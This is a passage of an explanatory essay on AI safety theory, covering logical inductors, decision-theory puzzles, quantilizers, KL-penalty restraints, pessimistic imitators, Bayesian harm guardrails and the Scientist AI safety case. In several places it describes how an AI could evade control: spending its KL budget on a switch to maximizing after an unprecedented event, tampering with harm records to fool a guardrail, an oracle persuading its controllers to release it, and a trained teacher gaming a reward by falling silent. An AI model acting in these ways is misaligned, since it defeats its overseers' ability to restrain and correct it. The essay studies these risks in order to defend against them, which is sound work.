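Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees describe what happens eventually, and the known bounds on how long this takes are poor. If we replaced the prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because each trader could win only a finite amount in that time. We therefore can't infer anything about a system's beliefs on a particular day from the fact that it is a logical inductor.

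A theorem from June 2026 explains why better analysis can't fully solve this problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can compute probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic such that every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1 and the probabilities of mutually exclusive sentences add up. If a program could, we could go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one of the two choices always works. The result would be a computable and consistent set of sentences that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

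The theorem does not mention logical inductors, but their limiting prices meet both of its conditions, so no program can compute those prices. If a program could tell us how many days to wait for the price of any given sentence to come within any chosen distance of its limit, we could compute the limiting prices by waiting that long, so no such program can exist either. A logical inductor's daily prices are computable only because they don't yet meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

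Mercier and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, that the probability of a general statement about all numbers should be the limit, as n grows, of the probabilities that it holds for the first n numbers. An assignment that also meets this requirement gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and no formula of arithmetic can define it. Logical inductors don't meet this requirement. Without it, some assignments are limit-computable, meaning a program can approximate them with a series of guesses that converges to the right values. But Mercier and colleagues consider these assignments nearly useless for finite reasoners, because we never know how close the current guess is.

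This criticism is a little harsh, because logical induction learns many useful patterns before its prices reach their limits. Theorists also often prove that a method works eventually before anyone finds a fast version. But a safety argument usually concerns the beliefs an AI has when it makes a decision, and a guarantee that doesn't say when those beliefs will become reliable can't support it.

### Why the final beliefs fail the test

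Alexander Appel argues in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a market that used a logical inductor's limiting prices from the start would not be a logical inductor, even though one would naturally expect these final beliefs to be the best ones.

Appel considers a branching tree of undecidable sentences. Level 1 has two sentences, the number doubles at each level, and exactly one sentence on each level is true. Every day, a trader sells whatever it holds and buys $1 worth of the next sentence in the tree. Prices never change, so the trader always gets its dollar back and can never be more than $1 down. The prices on each level add up to 1, so at least one of the 1,048,576 sentences on level 20 costs less than a millionth of a dollar per share. A dollar buys over a million shares of that sentence, which would be worth over $1 million if the sentence were true. No proof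 ever rules this out, and the possible gains grow without limit on deeper levels, so the trader exploits the market.

A reader pointed out that the sentences Appel first used were not independent, and suggested self-referential sentences that would repair the argument. The trader never makes any money, so the fault seems to be in the definition of exploitation, not in the final beliefs. Appel suggests weakening the definition, either by ignoring gains that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero, or by requiring the trader's value in some world to grow towards infinity instead of rising briefly and falling back to −$1.

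The same reader sketched an argument that the second change would not be enough. A trader could buy shares in longer and longer combinations of sentences, halving its spending each time and choosing combinations whose prices fall at least as fast. If all the sentences were true, its winnings would grow without limit. Only beliefs that keep changing can therefore satisfy the logical induction criterion, which is an odd feature for a standard of rationality.

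### Traders with aims of their own

The traders can be any efficient programs, and the definition doesn't require them to seek profit. A trader might predict well for years, build up its budget, and then spend it to move the prices that an agent uses to make an important decision. Malign hypotheses are thought to gain weight in a universal prior and then use it in much the same way.

*Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, a post restating an argument by Paul Christiano, gives a toy model of this danger. An agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. Each design is a string of binary digits, and it works only if a hash function turns it into a string that begins with 100 zeros. The function scrambles strings in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, and finding a working design by trial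 and error would take about 2^100 attempts. If the design's own first digit is 1, the rocket also serves the aliens' purposes.

The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one safe. The agent knows neither, but it can check whether a design works, and it would prefer a treacherous rocket to one that fails. The aliens send it the treacherous design, and the agent uses it. If the agent had known both designs, it would have ignored the aliens and chosen the safe one.

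A logical inductor is partly in this agent's position. A trader can compute a fact before the market does, and the fact first reaches the market through the trader's orders. The post doesn't show that any trader would have aims of its own or become rich enough to pursue them. It also leaves open whether an algorithm could take account of every fact its traders compute, which would remove their advantage. One reader suspected that this was possible but would conflict with making the algorithm efficient.

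The market has some protection against such traders, because they lose money on false bets once the deductive process settles the question. This protection doesn't extend to bets about what would happen if the agent did something it never does, because nothing ever settles them.

### How reasoning about an action can defeat it

To choose between options, an agent usually has to consider what would happen under each of them, including those it will reject. In the earlier $5 and $10 example, an agent that relied on proofs took the $5 because Löb's theorem let it prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing. The theorem says that a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P.

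The reasoning behind the theorem resembles an old trick with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Let S be a sentence that means "if S is provable, then P". If S had a proof, the system could prove both S and that S is provable, which together imply P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if S is provable, P is provable. By assumption, it also proves that if P is provable, P is true. It can therefore prove that if S is provable, P is true. This is what S means, so S has a proof, and so does P.

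A common repair for the $5 and $10 problem is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. Suppose the agent proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. It can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so it would conclude that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, which is a contradiction. An agent with consistent axioms therefore never proves that taking the $10 yields nothing.

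Even agents that use this rule fail Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it gets across and −10 if the bridge collapses. A troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it proves that crossing is worth 10, or if the chicken rule makes it cross.

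Let P now be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Suppose P were provable and the agent crossed anyway. Its axioms would imply that it crossed, since running its program would verify this. If it crossed because it had proved that crossing was worth 10, its axioms would also imply that crossing was worth both 10 and −10, so they would be inconsistent. If it crossed because of the chicken rule, it would have proved that it would not cross, so its axioms would again be inconsistent. In both cases the troll would destroy the bridge and the agent would get −10, so P would be true. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so it does not cross.

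If the agent's axioms are consistent, the bridge is safe. Staying put is still defensible, because Gödel showed that the agent can't prove its own axioms consistent. Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying. It has proved that if it crosses, arithmetic is inconsistent, even though a decision about a bridge can't affect arithmetic.

### The action that nobody tests

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that replacing such proofs with a logical inductor's probabilities may not solve the problem. An agent can use the inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action, given that it takes that action, and choose the action with the highest estimate, but still take the $5 forever.

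In this example, one trader starts with most of the wealth. It makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition turns out to be false. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 is accurate and the market cancels its bet on the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

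This proves that some logical inductors lead an agent to make bad choices, but the trader starts out rich instead of earning its wealth. Readers of the post pointed out a remedy for this example, where the agent can easily prove what each choice is worth. If the inductor immediately gave proved statements a probability of 1 and kept its other prices consistent with them, it would value the $10 correctly. But the remedy doesn't help when the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions, which is when logical inductors are most useful.

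Another remedy is to have the agent take every action occasionally, at times that the market can't predict. The trader then loses money whenever the agent tries the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost always. But trying every action is dangerous, and an action taken as an experiment may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice. In one version of Troll Bridge, the troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses as an experiment. Every experiment ends badly, so the agent never crosses by choice, even though doing so would be safe.

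Garrabrant gives a similar example in which the agent gains from being predictable. The agent takes either $5 or $10, and also gets $100 times the probability the inductor gave to its taking the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets about $105 each time. When it experiments with the $10, the prediction stays the same, so it gets about $110. It learns to prefer the $10, but the inductor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with about $10 each time. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

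### Knowing too much to choose well

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns information that an agent would be better off ignoring. A coin flip sets a bit to 0 or 1, and the agent sees the bit before choosing between $5 and $10. A powerful predictor knows how the agent would act in each case but doesn't know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large extra reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

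| Policy | Result if the bit is 0 | Result if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 if the bit is 0, and the $10 if it is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

If the agent sees a 0, it can no longer win the extra reward, so it takes the $10. If it sees a 1, it can't change what it would have done after a 0, so it also takes the $10. Before the coin flip, it would have wanted to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, meaning the agent would prefer to replace its own way of making decisions. Poker players face the same problem when they play a weak hand like a strong one, at some cost, so that opponents can't tell when they have a strong one.

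A Bayesian agent can solve the problem by using its prior to choose a whole policy, as if it had not yet seen the bit, an approach called updateless decision theory. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this approach with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's beliefs don't come from a fixed prior that the agent could return to. If the hidden information is the result of a calculation instead of a coin flip, it is unclear what the agent should pretend not to know.

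### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, respond to the problem of untested actions by not estimating what those actions would have yielded. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. After each one, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the option it chose, and the theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

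In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option for each decision and promises a certain reward. The agent also states how much reward it expects. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. First, its expectations must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must follow that hypothesis's recommendations infinitely often and find that the total reward from doing so falls further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

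These conditions solve the $5 and $10 problem. Suppose the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 gives a reward of 1. If the agent kept taking the $5 and expecting 0.5, a hypothesis that recommended the $10 and promised 1 would always promise more than the agent expected. The agent would have to test this hypothesis, and the reward would match the promise in every test. The agent could then reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and so must learn to take the $10 almost always. A wealthy trader can't prevent this by spreading false beliefs about the $10, because a hypothesis can only make promises about the option it recommends.

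Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its entire wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, the third hypothesis collects about 1.6, enough to cover one bid of 1 that earns no reward and part of a second. Because the allowance shrinks each round, the agent tests unreliable hypotheses more and more rarely.

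The agent needs more computing time than its hypotheses, but only slightly more. If it had only as much time as they do, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can identify an option with a guaranteed reward, their agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. They apply this result to a problem that has no consistent solution for an agent that knows every logical fact. One option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew what it would choose would always want to choose the other option. Their agent learns to take the 0.5, since the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

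The agent also learns to leave the smaller prize in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with a large prize only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. It resembles evidential decision theory in this respect, though it doesn't calculate the probabilities that theory requires. When an option's reward is random, or is something the agent can't predict, such as a distant digit of π, the agent eventually does at least as well as that option's average reward.

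In many theories of learning, the agent instead tries to minimize regret, which is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward another option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a two-option version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent is certain to choose the first option, it gets 0.75, but the second would have given 1, so its regret is 0.25. If it is certain to choose the second, it gets only 0.25 but has no regret. Minimizing regret would therefore reduce its reward by two-thirds.

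Their theory's guarantees hold only in the long run. The agent considers only the reward for its current decision, not how that decision affects later ones. It would therefore fail Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, because after a 0 it could not keep rejecting a hypothesis that correctly predicts a $10 reward. Oesterheld and colleagues also leave open whether the theory can require coherent beliefs like those of a logical inductor.

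The theory makes only weak predictions about how two such agents will interact. They can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that each treats as a single game, which many other learning methods can't do. But they can also settle arbitrarily close to any other outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself.

Finally, the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that predicts more reward than the agent expects, until the hypothesis has failed often enough. This is harmless if a failed test loses only one round's reward, as the theory assumes. It is dangerous in a world where mistakes can be permanent, because the agent would take a disastrous action to test a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for it.

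## Using Bayesian models to hold a maximizer in check

A designer who doubts that a maximizer's goals and beliefs can be made safe might instead limit how far the agent departs from behaviour that people already trust. The usual model of trusted behaviour is a predictor that imitates it, and the ideal predictor is Bayesian. Because this approach uses one ideal model to restrain another, the Bayesian predictor's faults matter as much as the maximizer's.

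### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed a simple limit of this kind, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a trusted person might choose and their probabilities. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from MIRI, where Taylor worked, illustrates the motive with a maximizer that is assigned to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash.

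Suppose q is 0.01 and one in a million of a trusted trader's plans would cause a crash. If those plans are all profitable enough to be in the top 1%, the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking one. If the most profitable plan would cause a crash, a maximizer would be certain to pick it. The quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was. This limit holds even if the designer hasn't listed the possible harms. The agent also keeps much of the benefit of optimizing. If profits follow a bell curve, plans in the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

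The guarantee depends on how rarely the base distribution produces harmful plans. If 1% of the trader's plans would cause a crash, a factor of 100 allows the quantilizer to cause one every time. The factors multiply if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Three decisions with q = 0.01 can make a harmful sequence a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so it is safer to apply q once, to a whole plan.

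### The KL penalty

Developers of language models use a softer limit. They first train a model to predict human text, and this becomes the base policy π₀. They then use reinforcement learning to look for the policy π that maximizes

E[U(π)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the reward and β sets the price of departing from the base policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x that the new policy produces. It is infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, described all the leading language models of the time as agents under this kind of restraint.

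The penalty is partly meant to prevent over-optimization, in which an agent keeps raising a proxy reward after doing so has stopped being useful. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who built a "real" reward function and a simpler proxy that nearly agreed with it on the base policy's outputs. They trained policies on the proxy and measured each policy's KL divergence from the base policy. As the divergence grew, the real reward roughly followed an upside-down parabola. A limit on KL divergence could in principle stop the training near the peak.

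A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. Another policy with the same divergence can give a one-in-a-million action a probability of about 38%, because KL divergence limits only the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base distribution's.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* concludes that the penalty doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that their size grows faster than the logarithm of their rarity. Suppose a faulty reward model gives 10,000 points to an output that the base policy produces with probability 10^−100. A policy that produces this output 1% of the time, and otherwise copies the base policy, diverges from it by only 2.2 nats, but its average reward rises by about 100 points.

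### What an imitator cannot rule out

These calculations assume that the base policy is trustworthy. In practice it is a model that imitates trusted people, and it can differ from them in ways that a small KL divergence doesn't rule out. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the backups, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.5% because it has too little evidence to exclude it. The divergence of the engineer from the imitator is 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that always deletes the backups has a divergence of 5.3 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the engineer.

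Training an imitator keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small. Neither limits the agent's divergence from the person, which is what matters for safety.

Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator leaves a maximizer a great deal of room. Their imitator, ξ, uses the universal prior and has seen a long record of trusted people's actions. Let U be the agent's utility function, E an event that happens for the first time after a history h, and v any value below the best the agent could then expect. The theorem says that some policy has an expected value above v, and that its total divergence from ξ, from then until the end of the agent's life, is less than

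d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits.

The constant d covers the code for searching a tree of possible actions and applying Bayes' rule, plus a few "if" statements. K(U) is small if the agent simply adds up its rewards, and K(E) is small if the event is easy to describe. The last term concerns the product of v and the probability that ξ gave to the history. A program that searches for a good policy needs this product to determine when to stop, and a suitable choice of v can make it simple.

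The proof uses a construction like the one behind the dogmatic prior. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is another that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. The program for this altered hypothesis is longer than the original by at most the number of bits in the bound. If that is 30 bits, the altered hypotheses together have at least about a billionth of the total weight. Data from before E can't reduce this share, because both versions of each hypothesis made the same predictions. An agent that starts to maximize once E happens therefore uses at most 30 bits, or 21 nats, of its budget, which averages 0.00003 bits per action over a million later actions.

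The agent can copy the imitator without using any of its budget, wait until something simple and unprecedented happens, and then use the whole budget on the switch.

This proves that nearly maximal reward can require only a small KL divergence. Whether such reward is dangerous depends on the separate argument that an advanced agent would secure it by taking control of the reward channel. The theorem also leaves open whether a very tight KL budget would be safe, since it shows only that budgets above the bound are too loose to prevent nearly maximal reward.

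### Why more data hardly helps

The length of the record of human behaviour does not appear in the bound, even though a longer record might be expected to fix this problem by teaching the imitator what people never do. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the first-time events still to come take longer to describe. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your second month of life with the simplest one of the past month.

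They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies only on counting time steps. Reaching step T for the first time is an unprecedented event about as complex as the number T, and there are always larger numbers with short descriptions, such as 10^(10^10). The next such number may be extremely far away, so the proof doesn't show that the agent will get an opportunity soon. The comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive on that point, because their developers have enormous datasets and still keep finding road conditions that nobody has recorded.

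Other measures of distance may do worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1% on this distance would let the agent move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even one that no trusted person would ever take. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only optimal actions become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible.

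### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, played the student and also served as the base policy. After each of the student's replies, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

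A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. When the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning. The researchers therefore capped the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats per episode. Even a cap of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 episodes.

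With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it spent almost its whole budget on moving towards silence but could not keep the student silent as reliably. GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts:

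| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, which halved the divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A budget for the whole conversation therefore describes the restraint better than an average per token, which would have predicted more normal behaviour in the longer conversations.

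Cohen and colleagues guess that fewer than one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," but they did not measure this. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from the people in the data than from the model that imitated them, as the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the claim that a maximizer can push an imitator into simple behaviour for a small, one-off penalty. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward function. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian model, and the experiment produced an unhelpful teacher rather than a disaster.

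### An imitator that asks for help

A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its hypotheses, so it gives an action some probability if any hypothesis allows it. To fix this, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a pessimistic imitator in 2022 that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. It assigns the remaining probability to asking the trusted person for help.

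For example, suppose the imitator has two plausible hypotheses about the engineer:

| Action | First hypothesis (weight 90%) | Second hypothesis (weight 10%) | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the files | 90% | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| Wait | 10% | 18% | 10.8% | 10% |
| Delete the backups | 0% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

An agent that always deletes the backups has a divergence of 6.2 nats from the Bayesian imitator. Its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, so any finite limit on that divergence rules the agent out.

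The imitator ranks hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the person, then with probability at least 1 − δ that hypothesis is never dropped. In that case, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

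The guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers, but the prior weight of that hypothesis may be tiny. If it is one in a billion and the acceptable chance of failure is 1%, α must be below 10^−11, which may let many conflicting hypotheses onto the list. In the extreme case they agree on nothing, and the agent can only ask for help. The probability of asking falls over time, fast enough that the sum of its cubes over all future steps is finite, but someone may have to remain available to help.

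Researchers also have no practical way yet to compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues think several separately trained models might approximate the list of hypotheses, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. An agent kept close to human behaviour may also lose some of the benefits of superhuman intelligence.

### Estimating harm before acting

A Bayesian model can also restrain a maximizer by checking its proposals. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The paper compares the model's hypotheses to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the person who is right, but the committee can't underestimate the danger if it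 listens to whoever predicts the most harm.

The guardrail uses the same kind of list of plausible hypotheses as the pessimistic imitator, and takes the highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis on it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time.

The proof considers 1 divided by the posterior probability of the truth. This number never rises on average, like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, buying the share and selling it at that point would be profitable on average. So there is at most a 1% chance that the posterior probability of the truth ever falls to a hundredth of its prior probability.

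Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0%, 0.1% and 60%. The average estimate is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would allow the action. With α at 0.01 or below, the third hypothesis stays on the list and the cautious guardrail blocks the action. Blocking it prevents a disaster if the third hypothesis is true but otherwise wastes an opportunity.

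An experiment with an exploding slot machine showed how much reward an agent can lose to caution. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and learned the rewards of the machine's ten arms. A reward above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. With a very low α, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With a high α, it rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the hypotheses.

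The theorem applies only at the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 99% guarantee needs an α below about 0.00001, and the theorem guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001. When the guardrail allowed risks of up to 10% per action, the agent died often, even if the guardrail was given the true hypothesis. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 turns would have a 93% chance of dying.

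The guardrail also has to learn what harm is from records that an agent might falsify. While the records are accurate, the hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data, much like the two hypotheses about the magic box and the camera. If the agent tampers with the records, the new data favour the wrong hypothesis. A low enough α keeps both hypotheses under consideration until then, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, provided the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

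If the true hypothesis is missing altogether, the bound no longer holds, and the hypotheses that best predict the observations may be wrong about rare harms not seen in them. Any real guardrail will only approximate the posterior, and an agent may learn to find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The guardrail is useless if the predictor has goals of its own. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an AI confined to answering questions affects the world through its answers, and may persuade its controllers to release it. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle gets its maximum reward for escaping. One remedy it proposes is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe.

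Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI project tries to train a predictor that never develops such goals. *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported the launch of LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build it. In July 2026, LawZero released a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

The first of the design's two main parts is training data that distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X". A model that only imitates text may also learn to imitate human goals and deception. The Scientist AI instead treats what people write as evidence to explain, and the truth of X as one possible explanation. For instance, if an author wrote that a drug works, the predictor must consider both whether the drug works and why the author might have said so.

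Second, the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. A prediction can change what it predicts. For example, suppose that announcing a 90% chance of a bank run makes a run 90% likely, and announcing 10% makes it 10% likely. Both forecasts are accurate. A 50% forecast that left the chance at 50% would also be accurate, but it would score worse on average because the outcome would be harder to predict. Training a predictor on the results of its own forecasts would therefore reward it for pushing the world towards extremes. Bengio and colleagues train only on a fixed dataset. When several forecasts would each be accurate if announced, separate code chooses among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm.

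A guardrail then withholds any answer that would raise the estimated log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold, compared with giving no answer. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds rise by about 0.69. It allows an answer that raises the probability from 20% to 25%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.29. The guardrail therefore permits larger increases in probability for common harms than for rare ones. Many permitted answers could also add up to a large risk, and Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that this does not happen.

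### How much the safety bound proves

The central theorem of the safety case bounds the probability that training produces a "dangerous" predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk of the specified harm too much despite the guardrail. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction at any level of loss. The probability is then at most C · R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

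The proof takes only a few lines because almost all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

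But the number is so small only because the errors are assumed to be independent. A neural network that hasn't learned to recognize slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, with no plan to harm anyone. The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training would favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but critics of the approach fear exactly this kind of accidental link between low loss and danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it on their own.

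The theorem also measures danger by the exact Bayesian posterior, not by the truth. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it. If malign hypotheses have a large share of the posterior, their predictions become part of the standard of honesty that the training aims for, and more computing power only brings the predictor closer to that standard. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the data are neutral, but the argument about malign hypotheses is that a prior that seems neutral may not be.

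### Whether a predictor can stay a predictor

One reader discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out the Scientist AI plan, thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. A predictor that understands how agents deceive people might come to apply that knowledge to itself. The reader also expected most of the proposed safeguards to fail against superhuman abilities. For instance, the predictor might be able to choose between several models of the world that fit all the data but give different answers, without anyone being able to tell.

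A defender replied that agency is a matter of degree and depends on training. Training a system over many years to raise a company's share price would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. Training it to give accurate answers, with no reward for what happens after it answers, is much less likely to do so. A truthful oracle also doesn't adjust its answers to thwart its users' plans, as a dangerous agent would if that helped it reach its goal.

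This is a good reason to expect less danger from a predictor, but another reader pointed out that the comparison should be between systems of equal ability. If a predictor needs far more computing power than an agent does to help cure a disease, the extra training might produce some of the agency the design was meant to avoid. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether the approach was more compatible with agency than people had realized. Bengio agreed and said that the earlier emphasis on non-agentic predictors could have been communicated better. The safety case allows developers to build an agent around the predictor, with the predictor checking each action.

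However, the safety case doesn't cover such an agent or several interacting predictors. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction and proposes experiments to test the assumptions. As of July 2026, the case was therefore a set of conditions under which a predictor would probably be safe, and developers had not yet shown that a trained system could meet them.

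## How far trained models resemble the ideals

The safety case for the Scientist AI assumes that training can bring a neural network close to a Bayesian posterior. Forecasts that capable AI will resemble AIXI or an expected-utility maximizer rely on similar assumptions. Researchers have started to test these assumptions. Better scores alone don't confirm them, because a model can become more successful without becoming more like the ideal.

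### Networks trained on random programs

A network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Suppose half of its training sequences come from fair coins, a quarter from devices that always print 1, and a quarter from devices that alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. After two 1s, the network minimizes its average loss by giving a third 1 a probability of 5/6. A Bayesian mixture gives the same probability if its prior weights are the frequencies of the three sources in the training data.

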